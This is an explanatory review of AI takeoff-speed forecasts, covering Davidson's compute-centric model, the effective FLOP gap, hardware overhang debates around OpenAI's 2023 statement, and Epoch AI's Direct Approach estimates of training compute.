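Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software, so their continuous growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software each grow at 40%. The total is 110%, which triples effective compute every year, a gain of about 0.48 orders of magnitude. If AGI needs a million times (6 orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as some weaker AI, the time between them is 6 divided by 0.48, or about 13 years.

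Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would need 10^32 FLOP and AGI would need 10^36, an effective FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude. At the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, closing this gap would take about 11 years, or about 15 once spending had reached her ceiling.

He expected faster growth because companies and governments would "wake up" to AI's value once it could automate around 6% of tasks. Developers would then put a larger share of the world's AI chips into a single training run, which could supply one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three would come from more chips, better chips and better software, at about 0.4 orders a year. Those three would take about eight years, so the average speed over the whole gap would be about 0.5 orders a year.

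Using a larger share of existing chips matters most when the gap is small. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, the larger share covers one of them, and the other takes only two or three years. Halving the gap to two orders of magnitude therefore shortens takeoff by about two-thirds.

### Why the gap might be ten thousandfold

Nobody has measured the effective FLOP gap, so Davidson began by estimating an upper bound. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below his requirement for AGI. He judged that a run 300 times larger still wouldn't produce AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, which would make the gap at most nine orders of magnitude.

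To narrow this down, he compared several kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute different tasks need | About 5 | 4 |
| How AI improves within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks need much longer training examples | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
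| Brain size and IQ in people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

For the first row, he used an extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores, which implied that the last benchmark to be solved would need roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the first. Chinchilla's better training method would reduce that to about 1,000 times, but real jobs vary far more than language tests, so he multiplied the estimate by 100.

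Davidson based the comparison within one kind of task on his impression of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. Those two improvements would require about five orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about four with the better recipe.

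Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Davidson took studies to suggest that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 successive 10% increases, which would add roughly 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Under Chinchilla's recipe, a model ten times as large needs 100 times the compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

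This extrapolates far beyond the brains anyone has studied. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI is much better at some tasks than others. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Davidson therefore raised the estimate.

It may also be hard to automate only part of a job. Suppose all work consists of 100 basic tasks, each job uses 90 of them, and rearranging a job around AI is impractical until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI learns the tasks in random order, employers will have little use for it until it has learned nearly 90. Then almost every job becomes partly automatable at about the same time, with only about ten tasks left before full automation.

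Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objected that several of his figures were lower bounds and should not be averaged, because the true value must be at least as large as the highest of them. The reviewer wanted to give much more weight to comparisons between different tasks, and thought the gap could exceed eight orders of magnitude.

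The objection holds for the evidence from brains, which Davidson agreed probably gives too small a gap. But it doesn't affect the argument about partly automated jobs, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap whatever the other evidence implies. The size of the gap matters a great deal because, in the simple calculation, a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes about 17 years to close.

### Research gets harder as it succeeds

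Cotra had assumed that hardware and software improve at steady rates. Davidson replaced those rates with a standard idea from growth economics, that progress rises with research effort and falls as ideas get harder to find. In its simplest form:

growth rate of S = c × E / S^(1/r)

S is the efficiency of software (or hardware), E is the research effort each year, and c is a constant. The exponent depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Davidson estimated r at about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware. At these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before for software, and 1.15 times as much for hardware.

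If effort stayed constant, progress would slow. Davidson expected the total effort ever put into software to grow by about 25% a year after the wake-up. Multiplying that rate by 1.25 gives 31% annual growth in efficiency, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

More research spending can greatly speed up hardware progress, but only after a delay. If total research spending to date grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow 85% a year. But that total includes decades of earlier spending and had been growing only about 5% a year. Even if annual spending started growing 17% a year, the total's growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. The full model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

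The equation gives a more precise version of Yudkowsky's reactor metaphor, and Davidson described his model as one way to quantify Yudkowsky's 2013 argument. Suppose AI does all the software research, the number of chips is fixed, and research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Replacing E with S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, so r plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's scenarios. Davidson's estimate of r for software is 1.25, slightly above the threshold.

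### How partial automation feeds back

AI can do some research long before it can do all of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three versions of the same production function, for the economy, hardware research and software research. The size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. As AI takes over those tasks, chips and software improve faster, and the economy that pays for them grows. This makes the next training run larger, so AI can do more tasks.

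The gain from automating some tasks depends on how much the remaining tasks limit total output. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and initially does them only as well as people did. The workers it replaces move to the other half, so twice as many people work on each remaining task and total output doubles. If AI then does its half in unlimited quantities, the human half still limits total output. Under Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, output can rise at most another fourfold, or eightfold in all.

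In Davidson's model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. Output grows by a factor of 1.25 to about 2 when AI does 20% of tasks, and by a factor of 4 to 64 when it does 75%. The exponent of 3 comes from the assumed strength of the bottleneck, for which Davidson had only loosely relevant evidence.

The same formula applies to research. In his January post, he guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. Both guesses are near the bottom of the formula's range, so they don't depend on AI doing an enormous amount of work on the tasks it automates.

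Equipment also limits growth in the full model. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would raise economic output only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the computing power for experiments.

### From eight years to three

Davidson's estimate did not fall steadily as he added detail:

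| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by speed, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary | 4 years |
| Median when AI research may also be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The full model includes delays that the simple calculation leaves out, so it first gives a longer takeoff. Help from AI then shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, more than any other step. The five-year figure therefore depends heavily on AI speeding up AI research.

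The last two figures come from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which Epoch ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random between conservative and aggressive values. Some combinations implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Epoch redrew the inputs in those cases, keeping only the training requirement for AGI. This mostly ruled out large gaps when AGI was easy to build, and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

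In the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the model's medians show how much of the acceleration comes at the end:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of software efficiency | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
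| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Ten years before full automation, the world economy in the model is still growing at about its recent pace. Five years before, it is growing more than twice as fast, but technological progress has barely sped up. The model has no sudden jumps, but someone who judged the speed of AI research from its first five years of acceleration would badly underestimate the last two. The model probably overstates world output because it assumes that employers adopt new AI as soon as it is profitable.

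The model's median date for full automation was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model with essentially the same training requirements. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI before AGI, and about two to faster growth in spending. The range was very wide, with a 10% chance by about 2030 but only an 80% chance by 2070. The model's online description gives results from a different run, with a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

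### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson did not simply adopt the model's results. He adjusted them by eye for what the model leaves out, and in June gave these figures for the number of years between 20% and 100% automation:

| Percentile | Model, whole economy | Davidson, whole economy | Model, AI research | Davidson, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
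| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Takeoff is longer when measured by tasks in AI research, because AI will probably be able to do 20% of those tasks before it can do 20% of all cognitive work. The measured period therefore starts earlier, when progress is still slower.

Davidson's own range is wider than the model's at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capability might jump. He gave about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity near human level, a single jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for the time people need to gather data, deploy AI in research and move to new work.

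The January draft had given similar odds for the whole economy: 10% for a takeoff of less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. For AI research, it gave 10% for less than a year, 30% for less than three years and 70% for less than ten. Davidson warned in January that these figures were not robust, and in June that they were still "massively in flux".

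Davidson also considered a historical argument for a slower takeoff. AI took decades to progress from beginner to champion in chess, Go and checkers, so it may not pass through the human range in most valuable work within ten years. He answered that few people invested in those games and that AI was not helping with the research. He added that AI has a narrower range to cross in paid work, because employers don't pay for beginner-level performance. These answers are reasonable, but he thought the subject needed more study.

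Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year of AGI, assuming people did not deliberately slow down. He estimated that human researchers were already doubling software efficiency about once a year. AGI would increase the labour available for that research more than tenfold. If progress sped up in proportion to labour, a tenfold increase would shorten the doubling time to about five weeks.

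The labour would be plentiful because training a model takes far more compute than running it. A training run of 10^36 FLOP that lasts about four months uses roughly 10^29 FLOP per second. If one AGI needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the same computers could run ten trillion of them. Davidson acknowledged that slow experiments and long training runs might slow them down, but he still thought a year would be enough.

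### What the model leaves out

Like Cotra's forecast, the model can't represent a new approach to AI that succeeds where existing methods would fail at any scale. Yudkowsky's objection to her forecast therefore applies here too, and Davidson's 6% is an adjustment he made outside the model.

The outside reviewer thought a new approach might not be necessary. Prompting language models to write out their reasoning step by step had recently improved their performance, and the reviewer would not have been shocked if another such trick led to AGI within a few years. In that case, takeoff could come much sooner and faster than the model predicts. But if the model's assumptions were right, the reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because of the larger gap.

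Even ordinary advances may save more compute than the model implies. Its formula multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The reviewer cited measurements showing that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, grows with scale. They suggest that an LSTM would need about ten times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much at 10^36. Extrapolating over twelve orders of magnitude is risky, but three more advances like this one would make the model's estimate of algorithmic progress too low by a factor of millions.

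The reviewer also criticised the default settings for ignoring that more thinking time can make up for less training. In one OpenAI experiment, generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that this tradeoff could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller and bring the date about five years closer.

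The formula does not include data. Davidson thought a shortage of data could slow takeoff, but that takeoff could be faster if good data were easy to produce. Another critic argued that AI-written text would spoil the web as a source of training data, and that larger models would still lack common sense. Davidson replied that AI-generated data might be better than ordinary web text, and that abstract reasoning might come with scale. He accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, for example for memory, which could delay it considerably.

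That critic also thought the model should assume much more duplicated effort among researchers, which would delay full automation by about five years. Davidson partly disagreed, arguing that when a field hires quickly, the average quality of its researchers falls and their salaries rise, so the returns to extra spending understate the returns to extra labour. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew.

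The model includes no delay between developing AI and using it. If companies are slow to adopt weaker systems, those systems do less to speed up research, and AGI arrives later. Davidson expected the delays to be short in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers. But the reviewer pointed out that even a short delay matters once growth becomes explosive. If laboratories need at least three months to put each new system to work, they can complete at most four rounds of improvement a year, however capable the systems are.

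Delays elsewhere could also make AI's effects more sudden. In January, Davidson estimated about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, before it could disempower humanity. Under Christiano's revenue test, that would be evidence of a fast takeoff, even if AI capability had improved smoothly.

The reviewer's broadest criticism was that nobody had tested the model against the past. One suggestion was to start the model in 2012 and check how well it predicted the next ten years, though a good result would prove little because Davidson had fitted some of the inputs to those years. Later measurements contradict one input. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that software for training AGI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years.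 Epoch later found a threefold gain each year, which implies a doubling in less than eight months. Davidson had estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and shorten the takeoff.

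## Whether earlier AGI means a faster or a slower takeoff (2023 and 2024)

In Davidson's model, which measures takeoff over the years leading up to AGI, an earlier AGI usually follows a shorter takeoff. OpenAI argued in February 2023 that an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely, but it meant the years after AGI, so both claims can be true. Even within one period, whether an earlier AGI means a faster takeoff depends on why AGI comes early.

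### Easier AGI shortens the takeoff

Davidson's median guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10^31 FLOP, or 100,000 times less:

| Length of takeoff | Median requirement of 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
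| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

When Davidson ran the full model with the lower requirement, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

Part of the reason is that the effective FLOP gap can't be larger than the distance to AGI. Davidson had put the gap at nine orders of magnitude at most, assuming AGI needs 10^36 FLOP. If it needs only 10^31 FLOP, the same reasoning limits the gap to four orders of magnitude, which was his best guess for its size.

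A similar limit applies to calendar time, and it doesn't depend on Davidson's model. If AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI is eight years away, the takeoff from 20% to AGI can last at most eight years. Someone with a short timeline therefore can't also expect a takeoff of several decades on this measure, unless they think it is already well under way.

Easier AGI also leaves more room for spending to jump, because takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI computing power. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could still raise that share by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected room for only one or two by 2030. In his simple calculation, which assumes no help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards. Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude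 takes about 7.5 years if the share can rise only tenfold, but less than six years if it can keep rising throughout.

If AGI is very hard, developers will have used up this room before takeoff begins, and by then chips may be approaching the limits of current technology. Davidson found it difficult to get his model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI needed at least 10^38 FLOP. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work would attract enormous investment and speed up research, so AGI would take another decade only if it were extremely difficult.

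The relation is weaker when Davidson measures takeoff by tasks in AI research. On this measure, easier AGI makes long takeoffs less likely but doesn't make very short ones more likely. The lower requirement reduces the median takeoff only from 4.3 years to 3.7. The 90th percentile falls from 14.6 years to 9.1, while the 10th percentile barely changes, from 1.6 years to 1.7.

### Equally difficult AGI comes later if takeoff is short

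Now suppose two possible worlds differ only in how much effective compute useful AI needs, while AGI needs the same amount in both. Where useful AI needs less, it arrives earlier and takeoff lasts longer. Useful AI also has more time to speed up research, so AGI arrives sooner. In Davidson's model, shortening takeoff by two years without changing the difficulty of AGI delays full automation by three years.

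Easier AGI and harder useful AI can both shorten takeoff, but the first brings AGI sooner and the second delays it. In an invented example of this, effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, then by one order of magnitude a year because AI helps with the research.

| Case | Orders of magnitude to AGI | Effective FLOP gap, in orders | Years until AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff | Years until AGI |
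|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4 | 15 | 4 years | 19 |
| Easier AGI | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 2 years | 9.5 |
| Same AGI, harder useful AI | 10 | 2 | 20 | 2 years | 22 |

Making AGI easier to build halves the length of takeoff and brings AGI 9.5 years closer. Making useful AI harder to build, but not AGI, also halves the length of takeoff, but it delays AGI by three years because developers must cover two more orders of magnitude without AI's help, which takes five years instead of two. A two-year takeoff is therefore consistent with AGI being either 9.5 or 22 years away.

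The example gives the same trade as the full model, two years of takeoff for three years of delay, because it uses Davidson's estimate that AI's help makes takeoff 2.5 times shorter. If AI's help didn't speed up progress, the size of the gap wouldn't affect the date.

Forecasters are unsure about both the difficulty of AGI and the size of the gap. In the example, an extra order of magnitude of difficulty delays AGI by 2.5 years, and an extra order of magnitude in the gap brings it 1.5 years closer, if the other quantity stays the same. Longer takeoffs will therefore go with later AGI if each extra order of magnitude in the gap tends to come with more than 0.6 extra orders of magnitude of difficulty (1.5 divided by 2.5).

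Davidson's assumptions are well above that threshold. He paired a requirement of 10^33 FLOP with a gap of three orders of magnitude, 10^36 with four and 10^39 with six, so the requirement rises by 1.5 to 3 orders for each extra order in the gap. With these pairs, the model gives AGI in 2038, 2044 and 2050 respectively. He paired larger requirements with wider gaps because he reasoned that if AGI is hard due to some tasks needing training examples that last for months, AI could probably learn many other tasks with much less compute.

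Davidson also became more confident that AGI would arrive by 2060, because AI could speed up research. For AGI to arrive later, it would probably have to be very difficult to develop, and the gap would have to be narrow. If the gap were wide, AI good enough to speed up research would appear long before AGI and make AGI arrive sooner.

### When hardware gets ahead of software

In the older argument, finding a missing insight could make AGI both early and sudden. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman instead argued in a 2010 talk that if insights come slowly while hardware keeps improving, AGI will arrive late and its effects will be abrupt. Sandberg summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

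They thought software might well be the bottleneck. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because scientists need the results of one experiment to plan the next. Sandberg thought 10,000 people would probably achieve less in one year than 1,000 people would in ten.

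If hardware is the bottleneck instead, researchers will build the first AGI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so AI can't improve much faster than they can get more hardware. But if researchers spend decades looking for the right software, by the time they find it they will be able to afford far more computing power than one AGI needs. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a delay of 20 years lets them run 256 copies for the original price of one. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang" and thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth intelligence explosion.

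Deep learning weakens the case for a gentle start, because the computers that train an AGI can afterwards run many copies of it. On the assumptions behind Davidson's figure of ten trillion copies, the number depends on the training requirement:

| Training requirement for AGI | Copies the same computers could run |
|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 100,000 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 100 million |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10 trillion |

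Even an AGI that was easy to train would therefore have many copies from the start. Sandberg and Shulman's comparison still holds to some extent, because an AGI that was harder to train would have far more copies. Davidson warned that if AGI takes less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there may not be enough copies to speed up research significantly. Tens of thousands of people were already working on the software for leading AI systems, and 100,000 copies would be only a few times that number.

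Easier AGI could thus shorten the takeoff that leads to AGI and lengthen the one that follows it.

### Money that nobody had thought of spending

A compute overhang can exist even when no chips are idle, because a company may have money for computing power that it hasn't thought of buying. Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, worried about this in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), two months after GPT-3 came out. He wrote that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects. Once executives at one of these companies saw language models as a source of profit, it could easily spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger.

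Jones thought existing budgets could support a 100- to 1,000-fold increase very soon. If the resulting model clearly outperformed people at a wide range of work, it might attract enough money for another thousandfold increase. He saw no shortage of text to train on but thought connecting hundreds of thousands of chips could be a serious problem.

Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months, but the largest training run of 2022 used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-3. Chip supply may be part of the reason. He estimated that the chips for GPT-3 cost about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's sales. Several companies couldn't all have built one at the same time.

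Gwern Branwen gave another reason in a comment under the post. Google and DeepMind could afford much larger models, but he thought they didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis, and an overhang can lead to a jump only if someone decides to use it.

Jones's argument also explains why easier AGI arrives so quickly in Davidson's model. If developers discover the value of AI while they are still spending little on it, they can cross much of the gap just by spending more.

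### OpenAI's case for building AGI soon

OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* described takeoff as the step from the first AGI to more powerful successors. In it, Sam Altman wrote that shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate and more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", but he didn't explain the claim further. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz (2023) tried to reconstruct the reasoning as charitably as they could. They didn't work at OpenAI and weren't fully convinced by the reasoning.

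They agreed that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but thought a slow takeoff was easier to achieve if AGI came soon. The overhang might be lower in 2023 than in later years, because a new computing technology or a flood of investment could suddenly increase the supply of computing power. A ban on large training runs would also build up an overhang if chips kept improving during the ban.

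Their other reason was that companies might find it easier to slow down together while there were few of them. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, were building the most advanced models, and most of them acknowledged the risks. Training also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Under this argument, takeoff is slower only if companies agree to slow it, so the argument doesn't depend on hardware.

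Even if a short timeline leads to a slower takeoff, people gain time after AGI only by losing time before it. Hadshar and Lintz argued that the time after AGI is more valuable because safety researchers could test very powerful systems, governments could respond to dangers they had seen, and the public could get used to living with AI. OpenAI likewise wanted a gradual transition so that people and institutions would have time to adapt.

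One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tried to quantify this trade-off. They guessed that a six-month pause in AI development would gain six months at the current level of capability but lose three months at a higher level, because hardware would keep improving during the pause. If so, the pause is worthwhile unless time at the higher level is more than twice as valuable as time at the current level. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. These are guesses, but they show that someone could accept the overhang argument and still favour a pause.

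Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and AI is hard to make safe, so hurrying lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot and safety is merely tricky, so hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with hurrying and 3% with waiting. Almost all of the difference comes from the jump from 5% to 50%, which the commenter made up. Someone agreed in a reply that companies probably have more direct control over their timelines than over takeoff speed.

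Scott Alexander was more doubtful about OpenAI itself. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison gives readers a reason to check whether OpenAI acted as if it believed the overhang argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### What a delay does to the overhang

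Hadshar and Lintz thought the overhang might be low in 2023, but Davidson's figures suggest it was high. He estimated that the share of chips used in the largest run could grow at least a thousandfold in 2023, but at most a hundredfold in 2030. On those numbers, an AGI built early would arrive while developers could still increase their spending very quickly.

The disagreement is partly about what happens during a delay. If AGI takes ten more years because it is difficult to build, and companies keep spending more on it, they gradually use up the overhang. If governments ban large training runs for ten years while chips keep improving, the overhang grows. With the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, $1 billion would buy 16 times as much at the end of the ban as at the beginning.

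Delaying AGI does not make takeoff faster if all other progress stops too. One critic of OpenAI's reasoning gave the example of everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years. AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be no faster because the world would have the same chips and algorithms as before.

A short delay also adds little computing power. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. At the same rate of hardware improvement, a fixed budget buys about 3% more computing power after six weeks.

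OpenAI's argument that an early AGI would be safer, because computing power is still scarce, also becomes weaker if the company helps increase the supply of chips. By early 2024, Altman was trying to raise money for new chip factories, reportedly as much as $7 trillion. More chips would probably bring AGI sooner, but they would also let its developers run more copies of it, which would remove the safety advantage of building it early.

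Defenders of the plan replied that chips in constant use are not an overhang. Developers would put each new batch to work at once and learn from every larger model, instead of letting a vast stock build up for a later AI to take over. The defenders also argued that chips designed for today's neural networks might not suit a very different kind of AI.

This is a reasonable answer for the period before AGI, since steady use of new chips makes a sudden jump in the largest training run less likely. It is less convincing for the period after AGI, which Altman's statement was about. A company that has just built an AGI can move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, so the total number of suitable chips it controls matters, including those already in use.

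### Altman's change of mind

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that takeoff had begun but that the world so far seemed "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He also thought the hardest scientific insights were behind OpenAI. The essay matches the combination he had called safest in 2023, with AGI arriving soon and life changing gradually.

Altman's tone was different in a 2026 interview at Express Adda, an event series run by *The Indian Express*. "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought," he said, and he called this stressful. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* places the remark 38 minutes and 45 seconds into the recording. A couple of minutes later he said AGI was "pretty close".

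His reason was that OpenAI's internal models were already speeding up its research. The 2023 statement had included a warning that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. Altman's change of mind suggests that he came to see faster research as the stronger influence on takeoff speed, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument was wrong about hardware.

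On 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people, according to Landymore. By the reasoning of the 2023 statement, such limits would create an overhang if companies kept adding chips while the limits were in force. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improved, which would let developers use the extra computing power in stages.

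### How forecasters combine their dates and speeds

No published survey seems to report whether people who expect AGI early also tend to expect a fast takeoff. The closest substitute is Davidson's 10,000 simulations, which give an AGI date and a takeoff length for each combination of inputs. Simulations in which AGI is easier to develop have earlier dates and, on average, shorter takeoffs.

Davidson set up the model to link difficult AGI with larger gaps and easy AGI with faster growth in investment, and he later thought he had made the links between inputs too strong. The 10,000 simulations show how dates and speeds go together if his assumptions are right, but they don't measure how many other forecasters share those assumptions.

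The same forecaster can link earlier AGI to either a faster or a slower takeoff, depending on the evidence. Christiano treated Olympiad gold as evidence for earlier and more sudden change, but the success of large language models as evidence for earlier and more gradual change.

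## Epoch AI's models and the disagreement inside Epoch (2023 to 2026)

Davidson took his estimate of how much compute AGI needs from Cotra, who had based hers on brains and evolution. Epoch AI, which coded his model, tried to estimate this from the behaviour of language models. It later built an economic model of how AI could pay for its own growth. The Epoch researchers who did this work agreed that compute drives AI progress and that progress is mostly smooth, but their dates for advanced AI were decades apart.

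### How long a model can pass for an expert

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) imagined a judge who reads a text bit by bit and decides whether a human expert or a model wrote it. If the judge can't tell over the length of a scientific paper, they argued, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers, because any defect would reveal that a model wrote the text. They called their method the Direct Approach.

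The method relies on a link between the judge's task and a model's loss. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, and no model can remove it. The rest, R, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. R is also the average amount of evidence each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text, so if R halves, the judge needs twice as much text.

Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops once 90% sure either way. That takes odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence for the right answer is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76 units. An ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76/R tokens. People miss most of the clues, and Epoch's median guess was that they need 53 times as much text, or about 93/R tokens.

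The Chinchilla scaling law gives R for any amount of training compute, C. With Epoch's central values and the best balance of model size and data, it is roughly:

R = 943 / C^0.1536

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time, has an R of 0.137 and could pass for an expert for about 680 tokens. Longer texts need far more compute:

| Length of text | Tokens | Training compute needed |
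|---|---|---|
| About 500 words | 680 | 10^25 FLOP |
| Low end of Epoch's range | 2,000 | 10^28 FLOP |
| Average scientific paper | 5,600 | 9 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Middle of Epoch's range | 21,000 | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| High end of Epoch's range | 222,000 | 2 × 10^41 FLOP |

A model needs about three million times as much compute to pass for an expert over ten times as much text, so small changes in the inputs greatly change the estimate. Epoch polled its own staff to choose both the length of text and the judge's handicap, meaning how many times more text a person needs than an ideal judge. Lowering the handicap from 53 to 10 raises the compute requirement about 50,000-fold. Barnett had criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the range of text lengths alone makes his own estimate span 13.

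Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to narrow the range. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, and researchers would compare their speed with that of an ideal judge.

The result is an upper bound, because AI doesn't have to imitate people to be useful. A Go program can beat every human player and still be easy to tell apart from one. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the method as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. To get a central estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the upper bound by five-sevenths. That lowers the middle figure in the table from 5 × 10^34 to about 10^32. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett also centred his own estimate on about 10^32, with a standard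 deviation of three orders of magnitude.

The weakest assumption is that a scaling law measured on web text will hold for ten more orders of magnitude and also apply to scientific reasoning. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, Barnett's introduction to the method, pointed out that AI companies had probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. Training on other text might keep lowering the average loss without making a model any better at science. Barnett thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he expected the existing alternatives to be even worse.

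### From a compute requirement to a date

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* used the requirement to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. It started from a training run that cost $61 million in 2023. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that buys about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude short of the required 10^32. Epoch expected spending to grow by 146% to 246% a year, adding 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude annually until spending neared a ceiling. Better chips and algorithms raise the total to about one order of magnitude a year, which would close the gap around 2030.

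The full model varied all these inputs and gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. It gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 57% chance by 2030, but the 90th percentile was 2084. Epoch warned that these results came from extrapolating trends and did not represent its researchers' overall views.

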